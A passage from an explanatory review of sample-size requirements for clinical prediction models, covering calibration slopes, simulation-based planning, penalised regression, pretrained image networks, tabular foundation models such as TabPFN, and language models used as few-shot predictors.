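*Prediction of revision adenoidectomy in pediatric patients* responded to this weakness by going back to the old rule of ten events per variable. It expected a very accurate model, and its methods section justifies the rule on the grounds that the formulas do not suit strong models. But ten events per variable is not reliably enough for strong models either. At an AUC of 0.9 and an event rate of 50%, the corrected calculation for 20 predictors gives about 15 events per variable, and even that leaves the slope slightly below 0.9.

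Missing data raise the requirement too, because the formulas assume that every predictor is known for every patient. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated models with ten predictors and an event rate of 20%, for which the formula gives about 900 patients. They removed values so that 10% to 60% of patients had at least one missing. At the calculated sample size, the average slope often fell below 0.9. Some scenarios required twice as many patients to match models developed on complete data, but no single multiplier worked in all of them.

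### Why a good average is not enough

When a sample size is chosen to give an average calibration slope of 0.9, many individual studies of that size can still have a much worse slope. A hospital develops its model on one sample, so it needs to know how likely that sample is to produce an acceptable model.

Pavlou and colleagues define an acceptable slope as one between 0.85 and 1.15. They simulated studies with an event rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.70, each with just enough patients for a median slope of 0.9. About 80% of the models with 20 predictors had an acceptable slope, compared with 73% of those with 12 predictors and 54% of those with four.

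Smaller models are less reliable because the formula gives a smaller total sample size for them. The number of patients per predictor stays the same, which keeps the average slope at 0.9, but with fewer patients in total the slope varies more from one sample to the next. The next table compares the targets at an event rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.75, close to the running example.

| Predictors | Original formula, average slope 0.9 | Corrected formula, average slope 0.9 | 80% chance of a slope from 0.85 to 1.15 |
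|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 580 | 670 | 1,174 |
| 10 | 1,160 | 1,350 | 1,614 |
| 20 | 2,310 | 2,740 | 2,835 |

For a model with five predictors, the stricter target requires about twice as many patients as the original formula. A small hospital using the original formula might therefore conclude, wrongly, that limiting the model to a few predictors makes up for having few patients.

The same paper gives an approximate standard deviation for the slope, which is about 0.12 in the running example, where the average slope is 0.54. By this rough calculation, fewer than one in 100 hospitals that fitted 20 predictors to 300 patients would get a slope of 0.85 or more.

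Pavlou and colleagues also tested their method on real records of 16,679 heart valve operations, after which 7% of patients died in hospital. For 11 predictors and an AUC of 0.73, the method gave a sample size of 2,250 patients for a median slope of 0.9 and 2,740 for an 80% chance of an acceptable slope. They drew 200 samples of each size, fitted a model to each, and tested it on the remaining patients. The results were close to both targets, although the calculation assumed independent, normally distributed predictors and the real ones included yes-or-no variables.

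### Simulating the study in advance

Formulas exist for only a few measures and a few kinds of regression. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework*, describe a simulation that works for any method. In outline, the researchers:

1. List the candidate predictors and create a large artificial population in which these vary together as they do in real patients.
2. Write down a reference model that gives everyone in the population a true risk. Its event rate, AUC and predictor effects come from earlier studies.
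3. Draw a development sample of the planned size, with outcomes generated from the true risks.
4. Build a model on the sample exactly as they intend to in the real study, including any selection of predictors and tuning.
5. Apply it to the whole population and measure its slope, its AUC and the difference between its risks and the true ones.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 1,000 times, and increase the sample size until enough of the models are acceptable.

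The researchers decide what performance is acceptable. They might require a 90% chance that the calibration slope lies between 0.9 and 1.1, or a 90% chance that the AUC falls less than 0.025 short of the reference model's. Riley and colleagues suggest matching the target to the model's use. If doctors will discuss a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia with her, the estimates for individuals should be stable. If a health service wants to reduce heart attacks across a population, net benefit may matter more.

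Fitting thousands of models at every possible sample size is slow, especially with machine learning. The R package pmsims speeds up the search by simulating studies at a few sizes, fitting a smooth learning curve through the results with a Gaussian process, and using the curve to choose the next size to try. *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation in Clinical Prediction* (Olaniran, Shamsutdinova and colleagues, 2026) found that about 1,000 model fits were enough, and that further fits improved the estimates very little.

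One of their examples has ten predictors, an event rate of 5% and an AUC of 0.80 in very large samples.

| Target | Patients needed on average | Patients needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of at least 0.75 | 315 | 431 |
| Calibration slope of at least 0.9 | 1,566 | 3,515 |

A few hundred patients are enough to rank people by risk almost as well as possible, but estimating their risks accurately takes several times as many. A study that checks only the AUC, which measures ranking, can therefore seem large enough when it has too few patients to estimate risks accurately.

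These answers are imprecise. When Olaniran and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, the two figures for the slope each had a standard deviation of about a quarter of their value. Different programs can disagree by more than that. Shamsutdinova and colleagues applied several to a problem with ten predictors, an event rate of 6.3% and an AUC of 0.82. For what they describe as the same target, a slope of 0.9 with high probability, pmsims gave 3,510 patients and samplesizedev gave 940. The ten-events rule would give about 1,590. A hospital should treat any such number as a rough guide and repeat the calculation under several assumptions before relying on it.

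### Sample sizes for machine learning

The overfitting formula requires the number of parameters, and for most machine learning methods nobody knows what number to enter. For example, the small neural network described earlier has 20 inputs and 1,101 weights. Counting every weight as a parameter gives a requirement of more than 130,000 patients, which is too high because early stopping and weight decay keep the network from using all its weights freely. Counting only the 20 inputs gives 2,410 patients, which is too low because the network also has to learn how the inputs combine.

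Researchers therefore usually calculate the sample size for a regression with the same predictors and treat it as a minimum, reasoning that a flexible method must learn at least as much as a regression does. This is a convention rather than a proven bound. In the insurance data described earlier, lasso models ranked patients well with far fewer events per variable than the formula would require. But the minimum is very likely too low for unpenalised trees and networks that have to produce accurate risks.

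It is uncertain how many more patients machine learning models need than logistic regression. Across three example problems, Shamsutdinova and colleagues found that the sample sizes calculated with published methods were on average five to ten times as large for machine learning models as for logistic regression, with estimates from 2,000 to tens of thousands of patients. For the running example, that would mean roughly 12,000 to 24,000 patients, which is broadly consistent with measured learning curves. Some of the study's estimates come from the 2014 simulation, which exaggerates how much data random forests need.

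Simulation doesn't require counting parameters, so the researcher can use a random forest or a neural network in step 4. The difficulty is in choosing the reference model in step 2. If the reference model contains only straight-line effects, a forest has no other patterns to find, and the simulation will show that it needs more patients than regression for no benefit. If the reference model contains strong interactions, the forest will look worthwhile. The researcher has to guess which is closer to the truth, because 30 events are too few to tell.

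*A Statistical Approach to Estimate Sample Size of Machine Learning Models* (Phan-Trong, Gupta and Venkatesh, 2026) starts from a model trained on pilot data, approximates it with many small linear pieces, and calculates the statistical power within each piece. But power is the chance of detecting that a relationship exists, and detecting a relationship takes less data than estimating risks accurately. The pilot data must also be good enough to reveal the real shape of the relationship, and a flexible model trained on 300 patients would mostly fit noise.

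### Penalties and their limits

Penalised regression seems to offer a way around these numbers. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients w that make the log-likelihood as large as possible. With the predictors put on a common scale, the penalised versions minimise

ridge: −log-likelihood + λ × Σ wⱼ²,

lasso: −log-likelihood + λ × Σ |wⱼ|.

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary regression. Only the lasso drops predictors, because its pull towards zero stays equally strong as a coefficient shrinks, while ridge's pull weakens. Uniform shrinkage is a simpler method. It fits an ordinary regression, multiplies every coefficient by an estimate of S, and then resets the intercept so that the average risk is right.

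All three would work well with the right amount of shrinkage, but in practice the analyst estimates that amount from the same few events, usually by cross-validation or the bootstrap.

In the running example, the estimated shrinkage factor would vary widely between studies. The simplest estimate of S is 1 − 20/LR. LR averages about 43, but by a standard approximation it would fall between about 20 and 66 in 95% of studies of this size. The estimate then ranges from almost 0, which gives every patient nearly the same risk, to 0.7, which leaves much of the overfitting in place. Samples with unusually strong chance patterns also tend to have a high LR, so they get less shrinkage when they need more.

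Pavlou and colleagues measured the effect of uniform shrinkage at an event rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.70. Shrinkage brought the median calibration slope close to 1 in samples that would otherwise have given 0.9. But it also made the slopes vary more when there were few predictors. With six predictors, the chance of an acceptable slope rose only from 60% to 65%. Shrinkage helped more in larger models. With ten predictors, an 80% chance of an acceptable slope required 2,460 patients without shrinkage and about 2,000 with it.

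In the heart valve data, uniform shrinkage and ridge both improved the slope on average but also made it more variable. Standard ridge tended to shrink too much, and a modified way of choosing λ did better. These samples had about 160 to 190 deaths for 11 predictors, far more per predictor than a dataset with 30 events for 20 predictors.

Firth's correction is a milder penalty whose strength is fixed in advance, so there is no λ to choose. In the simulations by van Smeden and colleagues, it removed nearly all the systematic error in the coefficients and kept them finite when the predictors perfectly separated patients who had the outcome from those who did not. They did not test whether it improves predictions.

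Pavlou and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size as if there were no penalty, then using a penalty anyway unless the model has very few predictors. If a hospital has only 300 patients and cannot get more, a penalised model will usually be better than an unpenalised one, but it will not perform as well as a model developed on 2,410 patients.

### How many published studies were large enough

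Few researchers calculate how many patients their model needs. *Overlooked and underpowered* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 radiomics studies published in seven radiology journals in 2023. Only eleven gave any justification for their sample size, and six had calculated it in advance. The median training set had 150 patients.

Only 12 of the 116 training sets, about 10%, were large enough to satisfy all three criteria. The median study fell short by 268 patients. Forty-six studies met the old rule of at least ten events per variable, but at least 34 of them still had too few patients.

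The real shortfall is probably larger, because Zhong and colleagues counted only the predictors in each final model, a median of 14, not the hundreds of measurements from which the researchers had chosen them. Zhong and colleagues argue that entering all the extracted measurements into the formula would make no sense. This is a reasonable objection, since a lasso does not estimate hundreds of coefficients freely, but ignoring the selection altogether makes the required number of patients too low.

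Sample sizes are not much better for cancer models. Tsegaye and colleagues (2025) found that only five of 17 studies using machine learning had enough patients, even by the minimum for regression. Kocak and colleagues (2026), in *Externally validated yet undertrained*, point to the same problem in externally validated imaging models. Testing a model on patients from elsewhere can reveal that it was developed on too few, but it does not add to the data used to estimate the model's coefficients.

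Researchers following TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction models, should now explain and justify their sample size, according to *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*. A hospital with a fixed set of records can do this by working backwards from its number of patients and reporting how many model parameters they can support.

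## Models pretrained on other data

With 300 patients and 30 events, a hospital can reliably estimate about two coefficients. Pretraining gets around this limit by doing most of the estimation on other data, such as millions of photographs or simulated tables. The hospital then uses its own patients' data only for the estimation that remains. Researchers call reusing a model in this way transfer learning.

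In the least-squares formula, sampling error adds p/(n − p − 1) to the error on new patients, where p counts only the coefficients estimated from the local patients. With 300 local patients, cutting p from 200 to 5 lowers this term from 2.02 to 0.02. The pretrained part adds no local sampling error, but it can add bias, because any signal it misses acts like an omitted predictor. Pretraining therefore helps most when the other data contain the patterns that matter for the local patients.

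### Frozen networks and full fine-tuning

For images and signals, the simplest approach keeps every pretrained weight fixed, or frozen:

1. Pass each patient's image through the pretrained network and record the numbers in the last layer before the output. These are the image's features, usually a few hundred to a few thousand of them.
2. Fit a penalised logistic regression to the features, as if they were columns in a table.
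3. For a new patient, calculate the features in the same way and put them into the regression.

Full fine-tuning instead continues to train every weight in the network together with the new classifier. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* applied it to 34 networks and 39 tasks with eye images, and describes it as the most common way to compare new models.

Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network fits far more parameters to the local data than training a linear classifier on its frozen features. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* gives the parameter counts for two foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for reuse on many tasks. A fully fine-tuned version of RETFound-MEH has 303,302,657 weights. A linear classifier on the frozen features of RETFound-Green has 385 coefficients, one for each of the 384 features plus an intercept.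 An ordinary laptop can fit this classifier in seconds, and the analyst no longer needs the images once the features have been calculated.

Without a penalty, even 385 coefficients are far too many to estimate from 30 events. Under the running example's assumptions, the sample-size formula for limiting overfitting would require about 46,000 patients. A strong ridge penalty reduces the number needed, and it works best if the few directions in which the features vary most also predict the outcome. Pretraining can produce such features, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for a particular disease.

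Full fine-tuning carries less risk of overfitting than the number of weights, 303 million, suggests. Training starts from the pretrained weights and usually takes small steps, so the weights stay close to their pretrained values. This works like a penalty that pulls them towards those values instead of towards zero. But the analyst still has to use the same 30 events to decide when to stop training.

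A method called LoRA lies between the two. As *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models* (2025) explains, it freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to some of the layers. For example, a layer with a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix has about a million weights. LoRA can adjust it by adding the product of a 1,024 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,024 matrix, which together have 16,384 weights, still a lot for 300 patients.

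### Transfer from everyday photographs

For years, most researchers who trained networks on medical images began with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs of everyday objects. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, tested how much this helped. They trained two standard networks and four smaller ones to recognise diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, starting from either random or ImageNet weights. They also trained three of these networks on only 5,000 of the roughly 200,000 images. The table gives the AUC for those three.

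| Network | Weights | All images, random start | All images, pretrained | 5,000 images, random start | 5,000 images, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (standard) | 23.6 million | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.936 | 0.937 |

On the full dataset, pretraining made almost no difference. A network with just over a million weights reached 0.958 with or without it. On chest X-rays, pretraining helped with some findings and slightly worsened others.

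Pretraining added 0.024 to the large network's AUC on 5,000 images but almost nothing to that of the smaller networks. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pretraining mainly makes up for using a network that is too large for the task. They also found that the networks reused little from the photographs beyond the lowest layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges. This makes sense, because a photograph usually has one obvious subject, whereas early eye disease may appear only as a few tiny red dots.

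People often cite the paper to argue against expecting much from pretraining, but it covers a narrower case than many hospitals face. Its smallest dataset was almost 17 times the size of the running example, and a pretrained network still gave the best result on 5,000 images. The paper tested only full fine-tuning, and only with weights learned from everyday photographs. Researchers have since pretrained many networks on medical images.

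### Medical image models with few labels

*Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026) tested BiomedCLIP, a network pretrained on biomedical images and their captions, on classifying breast ultrasound images with very few labels. The AUC was 0.791 with 1% of the labels, 0.865 with 5% and 0.892 with 10%. A linear classifier on the frozen features reached 0.952. The breast dataset is small, so 1% of the labels is a handful of images, far fewer than a network trained from scratch would need.

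The researchers also trained other versions further on captioned ultrasound images, and all of these did worse than BiomedCLIP on the breast images. The versions with every weight updated did especially badly with 1% of the labels. Their AUC was 0.533 for breast images and 0.560 for liver images, little better than guessing, although a linear classifier on the liver features reached 0.869. Extra training on a narrower set of images can apparently make features harder to use when labels are scarce, even if the information is still in them.

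Predicting the outcome of treatment is harder than identifying what an image shows. *Longitudinal Breast MRI for Early Treatment-Response Modeling*, published in 2026, used pairs of breast scans to predict which patients' tumours would disappear completely after treatment. Networks trained end to end on 113 patients overfitted substantially, so the researchers switched to features from a frozen network. The best model used the change in those features between the two scans. Its AUC in 70 other patients was 0.672, about as good as that of the best models based on conventional radiomics measurements.

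The AUC of 0.672 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.529 to 0.812. It is probably too high, because the researchers tried several sets of features and several classifiers and chose this combination by its test result. Freezing the network reduced the overfitting but could not add signal that the scans lacked or make a test on 70 people precise. Rahman's networks for brain scans were also pretrained on photographs and also performed poorly on new people.

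Freezing a pretrained network lowers performance when its features miss information the task needs. *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* compared frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of a network called TANGERINE. The frozen version often ranked second, behind only the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning improved performance on every task, with the largest gains on cancer-related tasks.

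Small lesions may explain part of that gap. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that the features of frozen networks lose much of the information about small abnormalities on X-rays. The researchers also trained all the weights of a convolutional network on the same task, to check that the images contained this information. A frozen network usually condenses the whole image into one list of numbers, and a classifier fitted to that list cannot recover what was lost. A standard ResNet-50, for instance, averages each feature over a grid of 49 regions, so a nodule that affects only one region contributes about a fiftieth of the average.

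The same study used class weights when it fitted the regression on top, so a hospital that copied the recipe would get inflated risks.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) likewise advises that tasks such as outlining tumours precisely or detecting rare diseases often need at least partial fine-tuning. It also warns that frozen features that do well on tidy benchmark images may do worse in ordinary hospitals. With 30 events, a frozen network and a heavily penalised regression are the safer starting point. If the important sign is small, though, the frozen features may miss it, and a fine-tuned network may overfit.

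### How TabPFN works

Tables are harder to pretrain on than images because what a model learns about one table's columns may not apply to another's. A model can reuse what it learns about edges in any photograph, but the third column of a table may be sodium in one hospital and age in another. TabPFN, the first widely used tabular foundation model, avoids this problem by learning a general method of prediction instead of reusable features. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe how they built its second version.

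1. A program draws the size of a table, the number of columns and the difficulty of the task at random.
2. It draws a random network of causes and effects. Random noise enters at the starting points and passes along the arrows. Each arrow applies some function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise.
3. The program picks some points in this network as predictors and one as the outcome. Each simulated patient gives one row. It then makes the table messier, for example by deleting values.
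4. It hides the outcomes in some of the rows. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, receives the whole table and predicts the hidden outcomes from the rows that still have theirs.
5. Training adjusts the transformer's weights to improve these predictions, over about 100 million simulated tables. After that, the weights stay fixed.

To use the model, the hospital inputs the records and outcomes of its 300 patients, together with the record of a new patient whose outcome is unknown. The transformer processes them all at once and returns the new patient's predicted risk. It computes a representation of each cell in the table using the other cells in the same row and column. The hospital doesn't fit any weights. Its patients' data serve as input, much like examples in a chatbot prompt.

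The training goal explains why this can work with few patients. For each hidden outcome y, training penalises −log q(y | x, D), where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, x is the patient's predictors and D is the rest of the table. Many different networks of causes could have produced a table that looks like D. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is therefore an average over all of them. *From keypoints to classifications*, a study that used TabPFN to screen for poor posture, writes it as

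p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ.

Here φ is one possible explanation of how the data arose, p(φ) is how often the simulator produces it, and p(D | φ) is how well it fits the patients' data. Explanations that are common in the simulations and fit the data well get the most weight. This is called Bayesian prediction, and TabPFN approximates it in one forward pass.

Suppose that 50 of the 300 patients have a high level of some blood marker, and that 10 of those 50 (20%) had the complication, compared with 20 of the other 250 (8%). Suppose also that there are only two possible explanations. Either the marker is irrelevant and everyone's risk is 10%, or the risks really are 20% and 8%. The data are about 17 times more likely under the second explanation. If irrelevant markers are four times as common in the simulations, the two explanations are weighted 4 to 17, and the weighted average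 risk for a patient with a high marker is about 18%.

Suppose the hospital had only 60 patients with the same proportions, so that two of ten and four of 50 had the complication. The second explanation makes these data only 1.8 times more likely, and the predicted risk falls to about 13%. An ordinary regression on this marker would give 20% at either sample size. Averaging over explanations shrinks a prediction more when there are fewer data, and the analyst does not have to tune a penalty.

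How well TabPFN works depends on the simulated data it was pretrained on. If strong, complicated relationships are more common in the simulations than in medical data, the model will tend to infer relationships that are too strong or too complicated from 30 events. TabPFN also ignores what the columns mean, so it can't use common medical knowledge, such as the fact that higher age usually raises the risk of death.

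### General benchmarks

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 public classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows from many fields. With default settings, its average normalised AUC was 0.939, against 0.752 for CatBoost, a strong boosted-tree method. Tuning raised the scores to 0.952 and 0.822. TabPFN also did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours.

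These scores exaggerate the practical difference. For each dataset, the researchers set the best method's score to 1 and the worst method's to 0. If the methods' AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.72, an AUC gap of 0.004 would become a score gap of 0.2. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN.

Newer versions of TabPFN handle larger tables. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the first version worked well up to 1,000 rows, the second up to 10,000, and TabPFN-3 up to a million. The company reports that TabPFN-3, in a single pass, beats all other models on the public benchmark TabArena, including tuned combinations of several models.

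Researchers with no stated tie to the company also find that these models do well. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight of them on 171 datasets, including eight clinical ones. They replaced half of each transformer's blocks of layers with a simple linear calculation, which lowered the AUC by a median of at most 0.002. The best model, TabFM, still beat tuned boosted trees after this change. With only one block left, TabPFN-3 lost 0.009 of AUC on a set of intensive care records and used about a sixth of the memory. The lower memory use could help hospitals that have to keep patient data on their own modest computers.

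None of these benchmarks is mainly about medicine, and the results above concern ranking. They leave open whether the risks are correct.

### A simulation with known risks

With real patients, researchers can only compare predicted risks with outcomes, which is imprecise when events are few. Ebrahim avoided this problem by simulating patients whose true risks were known, and registered the protocol in October 2026, before the main run. The study compared three recent models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with logistic regression that used Firth's correction and an intercept adjusted to make the average predicted risk equal the observed event rate.

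The 48 core scenarios combined four kinds of relationship between predictors and outcome, event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and development samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients. Each scenario had eight predictors, one of them pure noise, and the best achievable AUC was about 0.80. Another ten scenarios added complications such as 22 extra noise predictors. Ebrahim repeated each scenario 150 to 200 times for nearly all comparisons with the new models.

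The main measure was the average gap between each predicted risk and the true risk among patients given that prediction. A new model counted as better or worse than regression only if their gaps clearly differed by more than one percentage point, or by more than 0.3 points when the event rate was 3%.

| Result against regression in the 48 core scenarios | TabPFN-3.5 | TabICLv2 | Mitra-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
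| Better | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Equivalent | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| Worse | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every "better" result came from samples of 200 patients with an event rate of 3%, or about six events. In those samples, TabPFN-3.5 reduced the average gap by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points. TabICLv2 was worse at the same event rate with 3,000 patients.

"Equivalent" is a loose label here, because even a perfect model that predicted the true risks counted as only equivalent to regression in 12 of the 48 scenarios. Models labelled equivalent still differed in their calibration slopes. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, regression had a median slope of 0.72 to 0.75, so its predicted risks were much too extreme. TabICLv2's slopes were 0.83 to 0.85. TabPFN-3.5's predicted risks were slightly too moderate, with median slopes of 1.02 to 1.19 in samples of 200 and 500. The new models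 thus removed some or all of the usual exaggeration in small samples, but the differences at this event rate were too uncertain for them to count as better than regression.

More patients helped, but often not enough. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at the 3% event rate) and its intercept and slope were both within 0.1 of the ideal. The next table gives the share of 3,000-patient samples that produced such a model.

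| Event rate | Regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
| 10% | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
| 30% | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

The standard formulas gave sample sizes of only 323 to 1,845 patients in these scenarios, but their target, an average slope of 0.9, is at the limit of what Ebrahim accepted. Regression fell short even when it had the correct form, so the shortage comes from the data and not from one method.

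TabICLv2 did so badly largely because of one setting. The software divides the logit by a number called the temperature before converting it to a probability. Its developers set the temperature to 0.9, which makes every risk more extreme, so a correct risk of 3% becomes 2.1%. When Ebrahim changed the temperature to 1, the share of weakly calibrated models rose from 8–13% to 62–71% with 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%. A hospital that used the software as supplied would have no reason to suspect that the risks were too extreme unless it checked the calibration.

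### What the random designs add

A fixed set of scenarios can favour one method by chance, so Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random. These had 150 to 4,000 patients, 4 to 30 predictors, event rates from 2% to 40% and achievable AUCs from 0.65 to 0.90. Ebrahim then fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate where each method did better.

The results were more favorable to the new models. Each was better calibrated than regression by more than one percentage point in 25% to 38% of the designs and worse by that much in none. The gains came mostly in small samples with many predictors. With 3,000 patients, the fitted model predicted small losses. These predictions agreed with the core scenarios in only 12 to 15 of 48 cases. The protocol had specified that, in that case, the random designs should count as the more general result.

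The hospital in the running example has 20 predictors and only 300 patients, whereas the core scenarios had eight predictors, so it belongs among the designs where the new models gained most. They would probably give it better risk estimates than regression with Firth's correction. But Firth's correction shrinks coefficients only mildly, and ridge regression might have performed better with so many predictors. The random designs include no direct comparison between ridge and the new models.

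### Recalibration and real patients

Ebrahim also recalibrated the models on separate samples of 100 or 500 patients from the same population. In every scenario where they ran, all three new models were about as well calibrated as regression once the intercept and slope of each had been updated on 500 patients. Whether recalibration was worthwhile depended on how good the model already was.

| Model | Developed on | Recalibrated on | Average gap before | Average gap after |
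|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, 3% event rate | 200 patients | 500 patients | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| TabPFN-3.5, 10% event rate | 500 patients | 100 patients | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |

For models developed on 500 patients, recalibrating on another 500 helped slightly or made no difference, and every method of recalibrating on 100 did harm. For models developed on 3,000 patients, even recalibrating on 500 did harm, adding 0.4 to 1.1 points to the gap for regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2. The local sample was less informative than the data the model already had. Isotonic regression, the most flexible method, did worst with both sample sizes.

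The results change when the new patients differ from the old ones. Ebrahim tested the models on real data from stroke, trauma, sepsis and intensive care patients, in an analysis labelled exploratory because it departed from the protocol. In one stroke comparison, 80% of the development patients died or became dependent, against 55% of the test patients. The average gap between predicted risks and observed outcomes was 20 to 22 points for every model. Recalibration on 500 local patients reduced it to between 1.4 and 2.3 points. Pretraining on simulated tables did not prevent the error, because those tables contained no information about the event rate in another group of patients.

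The advantage in small samples reappeared where the event rate stayed about the same. For death within 14 days of a stroke, TabPFN-3.5 had a smaller gap than regression, by 2.4 points with 200 development patients and by 0.05 points with 3,000.

### Benchmarks on clinical records

Studies of real records mostly measure ranking, and on that measure the new models look roughly equal to older machine learning. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with 12 established methods on 12 tasks, mostly about cancer. According to the German Cancer Research Center's record of the study, TabPFN beat the best established method in two of the 12 tasks (16.7%). It was behind in the other ten, but most differences in AUC were no larger than 0.02. TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times as long.

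That comparison puts TabPFN at a disadvantage. In each task, it was compared with whichever of 12 methods scored highest on the test patients, and the highest of many scores tends to be partly luck. The confidence intervals do not account for this luck, because the researchers varied only the training data and kept the same test set. They also replaced missing measurements with −9, which tree-based models can easily separate from real values but other methods may handle less well. More importantly for a small hospital, the datasets ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients, so the benchmark provides little evidence about performance with 300.

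Shaktah and colleagues list 21 earlier published clinical studies that compared TabPFN with other machine learning methods. TabPFN did best in seven, the other methods did best in seven, and the result depended on the task in the remaining seven.

*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* comes closer to the running example. Its eight hospital datasets include one with 289 patients and one with 310. TabPFN and CatBoost performed best overall, while most other neural networks for tables were unstable and sometimes did worse than simple baselines. But more than half of the patients in those two small datasets had the outcome, and more than 120 in each did not, whereas the smaller outcome group in the running example has only 30 patients.

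Rare outcomes seem to be harder for these models, though studies disagree about how much. *Precision vs recall in surgical AI* (2026) tested TabPFN on six surgical tasks with data from 67,134 patients at one centre and 6,888 at another. The predicted risks were reliable in tasks with more than 3,000 patients, but calibration was noticeably worse when fewer than 20% of patients had the outcome. Ebrahim found no such weakness in TabPFN-3.5 compared with regression, even when only 3% had the outcome. The difference may come from the model version, the use of real data, or the difficulty of measuring calibration with few events. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* found that boosted trees were often still the strongest method on unbalanced data from emergency and intensive care, but that tabular foundation models were catching up quickly.

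In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, a benchmark of electronic health records, Pham, Nguyen Ho and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models of the TabPFN type made efficient use of few patients. Some variants for very large tables give the transformer only the patients most similar to the new one. These variants got worse as the number of columns grew and the outcome became rarer. Irrelevant columns make it harder to tell who is similar, and at an event rate of 2%, 50 similar patients would include about one event on average. Pham and colleagues propose learning a better measure of similarity. A hospital with 300 patients can avoid the problem by giving the model all of them.

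### Language models and very small samples

Unlike TabPFN, a language model can use the names of the columns. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (*JMIR AI*, 2026), Bigan and Dufour tested whether this helps with only 10, 20 or 50 patients. They wrote out each patient's measurements and outcome as text, added a new patient's measurements, and asked the model to name the new patient's outcome. They used the probability the model assigned to its answer as the predicted risk.

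The researchers tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on three datasets. The models predicted death from sepsis, spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and which of two types of leukaemia a patient had. All three datasets appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The comparison methods included logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and TabPFN. Each test used 400 patients, and the researchers repeated it with nine different training samples.

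With ten patients as examples, the language models had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94, about as good as the other methods achieved with 50. Their lead was statistically clear with 10 and 20 patients for sepsis and stomach cancer, and with 10 for leukaemia. Their AUCs also varied much less from one training sample to another.

The language models' lead came from medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced the names of the measurements with codes, put the values on a common scale and removed every mention of the disease, the language models did no better than the other methods. Removing the units alone made no difference. Pretraining on text had evidently taught the models which measurements signal danger, so they had little left to learn from the ten patients.

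A sample of ten sepsis patients contains only one or two deaths, far too few to fit a useful regression. A fairer comparison at that size would be an existing risk score, which also contains medical knowledge and can rank patients without local data, but the study did not include one. The running example has 30 events, which is past the point where the study found a clear advantage. At 50 patients, the sepsis samples had about eight deaths and the stomach cancer samples about 28 patients whose cancer had spread.

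Three datasets are too few to show how often the advantage would occur. Both authors also have a commercial interest, since they hold shares in TinyPred, a company that develops predictive models. Newer language models might do better than the two in the study.

The language models' predicted risks were very poorly calibrated, since nearly all were close to 0 or 1. Recalibration brought their Brier scores to about the level of the best other methods. But the researchers did not recalibrate those methods, and they fitted regression, random forests and boosted trees with class weights, which can inflate the predicted risk of a rare outcome. The recalibration also had to use the same 10 to 50 patients, and the resulting calibration curves differed substantially from one training sample to the next.

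## What the choice of model should depend on

According to Hu and colleagues, the best kind of prediction model for a medical problem depends on the sample size, class imbalance, non-linearity, the number of candidate predictors and the quality of the data. A general ranking taken from published results is not much help. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) collected 104 results in which logistic regression typically scored 0.78 to 0.80, random forests 0.81 to 0.84 and boosted trees 0.83 to 0.87. But the diseases, sample sizes, predictors and performance measures varied along with the methods, so a hospital cannot tell from these figures what it would gain by changing its method.

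### The deciding factors

| Factor | Favours a simple, penalised model | Favours a flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Tens or a few hundred | Thousands |
| Candidate parameters | Many for each event | Few for each event |
| Kind of input | A table of measurements that doctors chose | Images or raw signals |
| Strength of the signal | Weak, as in most prognosis | Strong, such as a sign that experts can see |
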